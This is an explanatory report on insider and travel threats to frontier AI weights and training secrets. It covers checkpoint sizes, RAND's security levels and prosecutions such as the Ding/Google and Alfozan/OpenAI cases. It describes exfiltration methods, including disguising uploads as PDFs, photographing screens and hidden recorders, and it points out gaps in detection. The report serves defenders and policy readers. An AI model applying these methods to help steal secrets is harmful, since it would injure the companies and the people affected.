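# Insider and travel-related threats to frontier AI model weights and training secrets

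## What is being protected, and who counts as an insider?

Insider threats to frontier AI come from people who are allowed to be where the secrets are. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company whose models match or exceed the best of their time, employs people who train models, write the training code and talk with colleagues about what worked. Any of them can take material out, give it up under pressure or lose it by mistake. Travel adds to the risk because a laptop taken abroad leaves the company's premises and comes under another country's laws. The employee carrying it may also spend days among strangers, some of whom want the employee's knowledge for their own work.

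States are among the interested parties. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission on relations with China, lists what China may want to steal: finished models, the algorithms or unwritten know-how for training them, and the chips they run on. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, describes the motives as mixed. China blocks American AI services at home and, as of April 2026, had bought none of the American chips that Washington had newly cleared for sale, yet it actively tries to acquire expertise, hardware and models. Secrecy can add a motive. When Anthropic withheld from the public its model Mythos, which is strong at finding software flaws, theft became the only way for an outside government to learn what the model could do.

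The assets worth stealing vary widely in size and in what a thief can do with them, and these two properties largely determine which ones a traveller could lose.

### Weights and checkpoints

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on the weights because they condense nearly everything a developer has paid for, including the computing, the data and the methods. Reported training costs were already $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing the weights requires all of those inputs again, but a thief needs only the architecture (the plan of the network into which the numbers fit) and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language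 models process). An engineer can remember the architecture, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. The thief can then run the stolen copy without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

During training, developers also save checkpoints, snapshots from which a run can resume after a failure. Failures are frequent. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Besides the weights, *FastPersist* (2024) lists three things that a resumable checkpoint holds: the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the position in the training data and the schedule that sets how large each adjustment is. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), the optimizer's state makes up most of the checkpoint's size, and training cannot restart properly without it.

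For security, the extra copies of the weights that checkpoints create matter more than the extra data they contain. A thief who wants to run the model, or train it a little further on new material, needs only the weights. But every full checkpoint contains a complete set of weights from some stage of training, and the systems that Han and colleagues describe store checkpoints across the memory of many machines and in remote storage. One machine normally holds only a fragment, or shard, so a thief would have to collect every shard, whereas the remote store holds the full set.

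The size of a weight file follows from one multiplication,

$$\text{size in bytes} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter},$$

where a parameter is one of the learned numbers. Eight bits make a byte. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters therefore takes 1 terabyte (TB) if it stores each number in 8 bits and 2 TB at 16 bits. For a checkpoint, Han and colleagues count 14 bytes per parameter in a common training setup: 2 for the 16-bit working copy, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 each for two running averages that the optimizer keeps for every parameter. The trillion-parameter model then needs 14 TB per snapshot.

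Real models fit the rule fairly well. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, should have checkpoints of 2.45 TB, and *ExCP* (2024) reports up to 2.3 TB. A more recent example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has published. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which comes to 1.4 TB. The published files take up 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who logs new models. Some excess is expected because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and developers often keep parts of a model at higher precision. Kimi K3 thus has nearly three times as many parameters as the hypothetical model but takes up less space than that model would at 16 bits. Storing numbers in fewer bits therefore makes a model easier to steal as well as cheaper to run.

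RAND treats the large size of frontier weights as an advantage for the defender, because a large transfer is easier to notice and stop. Sending two terabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 44 hours. But that size is no obstacle to someone who carries the weights out on a storage device in a bag.

### The suitcases in Malaysia

People have moved AI data by hand on a much larger scale than that. The Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each carrying 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer that the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. American export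 rules restrict the sale of such chips to China, so the company sent its data to Malaysia and planned to bring the finished model back.

Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and the training program because they did not expect to be able to change much once the drives had left the country. They sent the data by plane because uploading it could take months. At 100 megabits per second, 80 TB takes 74 days to upload. On a trip the year before, the drives had travelled in one piece of luggage. This time the engineers divided them among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs.

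They returned with several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters. Sixty drives holding 80 TB in total average 1.3 TB each, so everything they brought back would have fitted on one. The Journal's wording gives 80 TB as the total. *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, in Tom's Hardware, gives it as the capacity of each drive, which would make 4.8 million gigabytes altogether, but no hard disk on sale at the time held 80 TB. A total of 80 TB is also a believable size for a training set. Lockwood, a specialist in storage for supercomputers, puts the text used to train leading models at dozens of terabytes, and images and video take more room.

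The Journal's account relies largely on unnamed sources. AFP's article in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), repeated the account and added that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, but it did not independently confirm the trip. The engineers were not insiders in the sense used here, because they were carrying out their employer's plan. The questionable part was the use of the chips, which is a matter of export control. If the report is right, the case shows that the product of a training run can be more than a hundred times smaller than the training data, and that ordinary air passengers can carry it across a border.

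### Training secrets and algorithmic insights

Developers protect both a model's weights and the training secrets used to produce them. Training secrets are unpublished code, methods for selecting and cleaning data, recipes that fix the order and settings of each training stage, and the ideas behind all of these. Training code can run to tens of thousands of lines because it has to feed data to thousands of chips, keep the chips synchronized and recover when some fail.

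*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's sequel to its report on weights, defines algorithmic insights as techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and ideas the whole field already knows, but it includes a company's proprietary implementation of a public idea. Leaving out raw data makes sense because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from suppliers who also sell to others. A new method of cleaning that data still counts as an algorithmic insight.

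Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which they apply. Pretraining insights improve the main training run. Examples include the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and scaling laws, the measured relations between computing power, model size, quantity of data and performance, which let developers plan expensive runs. Post-training insights change a model after that run, usually at low cost. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer further training and turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. One example is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them in one go instead of producing each word itself. All of these examples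 are now public, but the insights that developers keep secret today are presumably of the same types.

Such knowledge reduces the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 per year. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead of a rival's needs little more than a third of the rival's computing power to get the same result. A single stolen technique would normally provide only part of that lead, though a few, like the transformer, have contributed far more than the average.

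Stolen weights give a thief a working model to run and adapt immediately, without doing any research, but that model loses value as better ones appear. An insight provides no working model, but it can improve every model the thief later trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with RLHF. A rival that had obtained the technique before its inventors described it publicly would have gained a way to make each of its later models markedly more usable. They therefore judge some insights to be strategically more valuable than any single model.

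That value depends on who holds the insight. A training recipe is of little direct use to anyone without chips, data and engineers who can follow it. Even an efficient method can depend on much larger investment. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but that figure excluded all earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A criminal group that wants a capable hacking tool within a month would do better to steal weights, while a state-backed laboratory with its own data centres might prefer the recipe. Someone with neither chips nor engineers can still sell an insight to a party that has both.

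### What a traveller actually carries

A 2 TB portable drive can hold a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits and be carried out of a country in a jacket. But someone must first copy the weights out of protected systems, and a developer can concentrate its defences on detecting or blocking that large transfer.

A login token is a short string of characters that a laptop stores after its owner signs in and that the company's servers accept as proof of identity. Its value comes from what the account can open, since the token itself is a few kilobytes at most and contains no secrets about AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that one set of stolen credentials may give access to several systems, because code, documents and internal discussions are spread across many of them. The company can cancel a token once it knows of the loss.

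Someone can pass on a method that fits into one sentence without copying a file or leaving a trace on any device, and nobody can revoke that knowledge afterward. Participants in the workshop behind *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The workshop also counted knowledge of what does not work as an insight. A researcher who mentions over dinner that a promising approach failed may save a competitor months of expensive experiments.

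These cases suggest that travellers more often carry access and knowledge than weights. RAND's recommendations are consistent with this, since they keep weights on servers and off laptops from the second of its five levels of protection. Most staff do not need to read the full weights, but many researchers and engineers must know the architecture to do their jobs.

The small models that researchers use to test ideas are an exception. One with 8 billion parameters takes only 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on almost any laptop. Even if such a model has no commercial value, it may reveal an unpublished technique, because weights can show something about how they were produced. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list local copies of code, experimental notebooks, chat logs and drafts of conference talks among the places where insights collect. A single training recipe often exists as code,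 as an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it. Wiping a laptop before departure removes the code and the document from the device, but not what the traveler remembers.

### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

In this report, an insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, is forced to misuse it, or exposes protected material through carelessness. The most familiar kind is the malicious insider, who may be motivated by money, conviction, resentment or the prospect of a better job elsewhere. RAND's examples come from the history of espionage rather than AI. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes, a US defence analyst, spied for Cuba because of her political views.

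A coerced insider acts under threat, whether of violence, prosecution, financial ruin or harm to relatives. An adversary can create the weakness it exploits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe persuading an employee to do a small improper favour that seems harmless, then revealing that it was a serious offence and demanding more in return for silence. Lohn told the congressional commission that China has drawn AI researchers with both "carrots" and "sticks". The carrots are recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, and the stick is Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make Chinese nationals abroad return home. Lohn names no AI researcher whom Fox Hunt reached, so the evidence that AI researchers have been pressured is weaker than the evidence that they have been offered inducements.

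Careless insiders intend no harm. They leave a password in view, put too much on a conference slide or answer a friendly stranger's technical question in more detail than they should. According to figures cited in RAND's report on weights, 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on the software-sharing site GitHub contain an unprotected password or key. These figures describe workers and programmers in general. Staff at an AI company may be more careful, but they also come from a research culture that rewards openness, and they do not always know which details their employer considers secret.

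The distinction matters because what deters one kind of insider may not deter another. The prospect of prison may deter a would-be thief, but it has little effect on someone who does not realise they are revealing too much in a conversation. It may even help an extortionist, since an employee who fears punishment for a first small lapse has a reason to hide it. A careless employee can also become a coerced one in a single evening, which is how the manufactured favour works.

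Two groups are borderline cases. Former employees no longer have access, but they take their knowledge with them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list them as a separate risk for insights. A traveller whose phone is broken into despite every reasonable precaution is the victim of an outside attack, not an insider, though the employer may lose the same material as it would to an insider.

### RAND's scales of attackers and protection

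The protection needed depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is a set of measures meant to stop attacks of that class.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker | Aim of the matching security level |
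|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies, insider | SL3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
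| OC4 | 100 specialists in several fields, one year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4: likely to stop most such operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, several years | Up to $1 billion | Leading state pursuing a top priority | SL5: a plausible claim to stop most such operations |

RAND words SL5 more weakly than the lower levels, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand most of the attacks in question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to algorithmic insights, using insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5. A company may reasonably protect different assets at different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

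Insiders are hard to place on a scale that ranks attackers by money and manpower. A disgruntled researcher has neither a team nor a million dollars, but already has the access that outside hackers must spend months trying to gain. RAND places insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

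SL3 does not settle the insider problem, because RAND defines each attacker class to include the capacities of all those below it. An intelligence agency in OC4 or OC5 can therefore use an insider too, and can add professional handlers, technical support and patience. It can bribe or threaten someone who already works at the company. It can also train a candidate for years and help that person get hired, which RAND considers costly but highly effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that such plants remain difficult to detect. At ISL4, they would limit the damage by dividing research into sealed compartments, so that one operative can reach only one area.

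Careless insiders can help even the least capable attackers. Experts in the 2026 study judged several routes feasible for OC1, the amateur with a few days and $1,000, including exposed credentials, social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker) and former employees. These routes demand little skill because they exploit the defender's lapses.

Both reports rest on expert judgment rather than counts of actual thefts. The first drew on interviews with 32 specialists, including two experts on insider threats, and the second on a workshop with 20 participants, one of whom was listed as an expert in AI research. The experts disagreed widely about what the most capable states can do but largely agreed about insiders. Those in the first study considered insiders a significant source of risk, and those in the second ranked human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring and sounding out people)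 as the most pressing threat to algorithmic insights.

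## How have insiders taken AI secrets, and how are they prosecuted?

Court records offer a partial check on those expert judgments. Only a handful of cases exist, most from northern California, but an indictment or complaint usually gives dates, file counts and flight bookings, which a workshop of experts cannot provide. In the best-documented case, a San Francisco jury convicted software engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing Google's trade secrets.

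### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding started at Google in May 2019. He worked on software that makes graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most widely used to train AI models) run efficiently in the company's data centres, and he was authorised to read confidential documents about those centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts what he took into seven categories. Three cover Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and the machines and software that surround them. Two cover its GPU machines and their software, and two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together, the documents describe how to make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They include no model weights, but they could have saved a company a good deal of engineering work if it wanted to train its own large models.

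Ding copied the files between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He pasted their contents into a note-taking application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors say this method helped him evade immediate detection. The indictment cites more than 1,000 files, and the government later gave a total of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Some press reports mention only 2,000 pages, presumably because they count just the material that prosecutors presented as trade secrets.

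Meanwhile, Ding was involved with two technology companies in China and told Google about neither. In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, sent him emails showing that it had offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. He flew to China on 29 October and stayed for almost five months, meeting investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for coordinating AI chips, similar to software he knew from Google. That November he transferred 7 percent of Zhisuan to an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, in exchange for capital, and pitched the company at a MiraclePlus conference in Beijing. He also circulated a document among colleagues that mentioned their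 experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he was in China again and uploaded more files to a second personal account. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. He also signed an affidavit saying he had permanently deleted every copy, but he did not mention the earlier files. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned by email.

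Ding had also downloaded the previously stolen files from the cloud to his own computer. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* places that download less than two weeks before he resigned, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* places it less than two weeks before he left the company. Under either account, the download came after the affidavit.

Google discovered the larger theft after learning, on or about 29 December, that Ding had appeared on stage in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, which showed a year of uploads. Footage from the entrance to his building showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The colleague, an intern according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, told Google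 that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be at work. Google's security staff collected his laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched the house on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited the network access of staff travelling to China, North Korea or Iran. Its systems also compared where an employee badged in with where their account logged on, and raised an alert if the locations differed. The indictment records no such alert during the days of the false badge scans, and it leaves open whether Ding was logging on at the time. It does establish that Google had logged the first year's uploads without recognising them as theft, and that after Ding admitted to a smaller upload, the company relied on his signed statement for three weeks before the search that exposed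 the earlier ones.

### Theft and economic espionage

US law has two criminal offences for stealing a trade secret. Section 1832 of title 18, the federal criminal code, covers ordinary theft. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took the secret, intended it to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. Section 1831, economic espionage, requires instead that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", a term that includes companies a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine for each count of theft, and up to 15 years and a $5 million fine for each count of espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets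 partially overturned* (2026).

Prosecutors charged Ding with both offences for each of the seven categories, for 14 counts in total. Before trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the espionage statute could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument, ruling that section 1831 does not require government involvement despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. The offence depends on what the thief intended or knew. In January 2026 the jury took about three hours to convict Ding on every count, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

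Seven months later Chhabria threw out the espionage half of the verdict, mainly because of timing. The charges covered uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that Ding had the Chinese state in mind came from the autumn and winter of 2023, when he quoted national AI policy to investors, applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai and planned to sell to state agencies and universities. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to hand secrets to an official. The evidence from late 2023 suggested only that he later hoped to "make money off the Chinese government".

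Prosecutors might have succeeded if they had presented Ding's December 2023 download of the stolen files as a separate theft, because his interest in state customers was well documented by then. At a hearing after the trial, Judge Chhabria told them they had never presented it to the jury that way. The prosecutors replied that the uploads and the download were part of one continuing scheme, and that Ding could have formed the plan to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer what someone intended in April from what he did in the autumn.

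Despite the acquittal, a thief with private commercial motives can be convicted under section 1831. The Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage* reports that Ji Wang also wanted to start a business in China, using defence research from his employer, and that the jury found him guilty of both espionage and theft.

Ding's theft convictions stood. Chhabria had refused a new trial in June, citing what he called overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. On 1 September 2026, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for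 stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range for the offence was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit, and Chhabria exceeded it because he thought it understated a "systematic, brazen effort".

The gap between that range and the statutory maximum of 10 years per count matters for deterrence, because an engineer considering a similar theft would look at the sentences judges actually impose, and one year is a light penalty if the stolen material can launch a company. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal in Ding's case, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

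### What makes something a trade secret

Ding mainly argued at trial that the documents were not trade secrets. His lawyer told the jury that Google and the prosecutors were turning workplace rules into criminal law. Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes her as saying that being a bad employee is "not a crime."

Breaking a company rule is not by itself trade secret theft. Section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret as business, scientific, technical or similar information that meets two conditions. It must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Its owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information may be intangible, and whether or how it is stored does not matter,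 so model weights, an unwritten training method, or the knowledge that an approach fails can qualify in principle. Weights that the developer has published are no longer a trade secret, though the method used to train the model may still be one.

Security measures can meet the "reasonable measures" standard even if they sometimes fail. The jury convicted even though Google's controls failed to stop the theft of more than 1,000 files. The indictment lists Google's guards and badge readers, two-factor login, logs of file transfers, access only for staff whose duties required it, signed confidentiality agreements and repeated training. It also lists the rules on reporting work abroad and the automatic limits for travellers to China, North Korea and Iran. Prosecutors thus used a travel policy as part of their proof that the stolen documents were trade secrets.

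This gives developers a legal reason to put travel and device rules in writing, even if the rules don't prevent theft. If a company lets researchers take laptops full of unpublished training code anywhere, without instructions, and the code turns up at a competitor, the defendant's lawyer can argue that the company never treated it as secret. The company can rebut that argument with a written rule that keeps such code on servers or requires staff to travel with a laptop issued for one trip. A written rule also makes it harder for an employee to claim ignorance. A rule that everybody ignores is weaker evidence, because the lawyer can point to colleagues who broke it without consequence.

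Ding signed an employment agreement, a code of conduct and finally an affidavit of deletion, but none of them stopped him. Such documents are mostly useful afterwards, in court.

### Xuechen Li, xAI and OpenAI

A company can also sue, and a civil case can move much faster than a prosecution. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (section 1836) lets owners seek injunctions against use or disclosure, and damages, which a court may triple if the taking was wilful and malicious. The owner has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

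Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li was one of its first 20 or so engineers and had worked on every layer of its technology. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, the company alleges that Li copied confidential material to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned to join its rival OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) adds the allegation that he had just sold about $7 million of company stock. xAI also alleges that Li, with a criminal lawyer present, admitted in writing that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks.

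*The 7 Million Betrayal*, from the trade site Breached.company, says xAI discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of software that detects outgoing data. If that date is right, the company took 17 days to find the copying and another 17 to sue. A judge issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September, five days after the complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that by then Li also faced a criminal investigation, and that his lawyer worried Li could incriminate himself by complying with parts of the order. The article describes the material at issue as xAI's "entire code base".

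xAI's *Complaint* (2025) begins with breach of Li's confidentiality agreement. A contract claim has an advantage for the employer, since it can cover confidential information that fails the legal test for a trade secret. The company also asked the court to keep Li from working at OpenAI for the time being. The 2016 Act limits such requests: a court may not bar someone from a job outright, and any conditions it sets must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. A researcher who changes employers therefore takes a good deal of know-how along quite lawfully.

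In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to obtain its secrets and had enticed two engineers, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, to take source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, let xAI amend it, and dismissed it for good on 15 June. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that Li revealed xAI's secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. She did not find that Li took nothing. Hiring someone who stole files does not make the new employer liable, and the former employer usually cannot see what happened inside its rival, so it has difficulty pleading a link between the theft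 and the rival, let alone proving one.

### Photographs on the night before a flight to Iran

In February 2026 federal prosecutors in northern California announced charges against three engineers: Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Both sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi worked for a company that designs phone processors. The secrets concern the security and cryptography of phone processors. They are not AI secrets in the narrow sense, but the indictment links copying to travel more closely than any of the AI cases do.

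Prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform, and that copies ended up on personal devices and on the work devices of the other two defendants. Google's security systems flagged her activity in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. She then swore in an affidavit that she had shared nothing confidential outside Google, which prosecutors say was false. According to the indictment, she and Khosravi then began photographing computer screens instead of transferring documents. The night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about two dozen pictures of Khosravi's work screen, which showed his employer's chip secrets. The pictures were allegedly opened in Iran on a device linked to her.

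The charges are conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage, which would have required them to prove intent to benefit the Iranian state, or knowledge that the theft would benefit it. Taking controlled technology to Iran can break export law even if the technology was not stolen.

If the account is accurate, it shows a gap in device rules. A company can inspect the laptop an employee takes on a trip and log every file that leaves its network, but neither measure detects an employee using a personal phone to record a screen at home. Limiting which documents open outside the office would help more, though it would make work harder for people who legitimately work from home.

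### A recorder in a meeting room

In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper on 30 September 2026. It was in a port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) names the suspect as Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates. He had no authority to enter it or attend its meetings, where executives often discussed unpublished research and technical progress. The room itself had no camera when the recorder was installed, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

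FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) cites a court filing that says he had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors say in later filings that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged him over WhatsApp to come home and join an AI initiative, and that Alfozan agreed but wanted to wait until his stock vested. He earned $385,000 a year and had an equity grant of $2.2 million.

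Prosecutors suggest in a filing that he may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers dispute that he was fleeing and point out that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. On 19 October a judge ordered him held without bail. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

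The initial charge was interception of oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, rather than trade-secret theft. It was probably the quickest charge to bring, because prosecutors do not need to show what the recorder captured or that any of it was a trade secret. The recorder's contents were encrypted when OpenAI found it. Prosecutors have said that more serious charges may follow.

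### When the suspect or the secret has left the country

Section 1837 extends the trade-secret laws to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation under US law, or if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the offence. Ding, who copied files from a Californian employer, met the first condition wherever he was because he had been a permanent resident since 2021. An engineer on a temporary visa who copies code in San Francisco and delivers it in another country would meet the second. The law is less certain to reach a foreign employee of an overseas office who never accesses anything in the United States. In a dispute between the radio makers Motorola and Hytera, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that Section 1837 also applies to civil claims.

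US jurisdiction over a suspect is of little use if the authorities cannot arrest him. At Alfozan's bail hearing, prosecutors noted that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, and the judge remarked, "Once he leaves, there's no getting him back". Ali Alzabarah, whom US authorities accused of using a job at Twitter to help Saudi officials, had earlier left the country before prosecutors could charge him. This risk explains why investigators take one-way tickets so seriously, and why the searches and arrests in the Ding and Alfozan cases came so close to a departure date. If a company waits to call the FBI until its investigation is complete, the suspect may already have left.

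The US can sanction beneficiaries of trade-secret theft who stay abroad. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) requires penalties for foreign persons or companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant trade-secret theft that threatens US security or the economy. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools from an insider at a US defence contractor, according to the National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. In October the State Department applied it to Ding's company Zhisuan, to MiraclePlus and to three linked firms.

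MiraclePlus denies that it ever invested in Zhisuan. The indictment describes a signed agreement to exchange shares for capital, so MiraclePlus could still dispute that it paid any money. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said none of the country's progress in AI came from theft. Losing access to American banks is probably a heavier penalty for an incubator that works with many start-ups than the prison term was for Ding. The State Department could impose the sanctions without first proving its case to a jury.

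### Reporting lawbreaking without committing theft

The same body of law protects some disclosures. Under section 1833(b), nobody is criminally or civilly liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in court filings made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements or in a policy the agreements cite. If they don't, they cannot collect enhanced damages or legal fees from the employee they failed to inform.

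The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, in public posts or to foreign officials, or disclosures about a safety concern that involves no suspected breach of law. It also does not excuse breaking into systems to obtain the evidence. An AI researcher who thinks an employer is lying to a regulator can take the relevant document to that regulator or to a lawyer, but copying a whole code base would be hard to defend as "solely" for that purpose.

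### How the cases compare

| Case | Asset | Channel | Timing | Time to detection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | Personal cloud accounts | Over a year, then again in the month he resigned | About 19 months from the first upload | Theft convictions; both sides appealing |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Source code | Personal storage | Three days before resigning | 17 days | Restraining order in September 2025 |
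| Ghandali, Ghandali and Khosravi (alleged) | Phone-chip security documents | Messaging platform, photographs of screens | Some photographs the night before a trip | Google flagged part of it in August 2023 | Indicted in February 2026 |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Conversations | Hidden recorder | Two weeks before a planned one-way flight | About two days | In custody as of October 2026 |

Every case includes an act close to a departure, either from the employer or from the country, which supports the common practice of watching people more closely once they give notice. But Ding finished his main series of uploads, which contained nearly all the files he took, almost eight months before he resigned. A company that examined only his final month of activity would have found the few files he took in December but missed the thousand he had taken earlier. It is better to treat a resignation,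 or one suspicious transfer, as a reason to review at least a year of logs.

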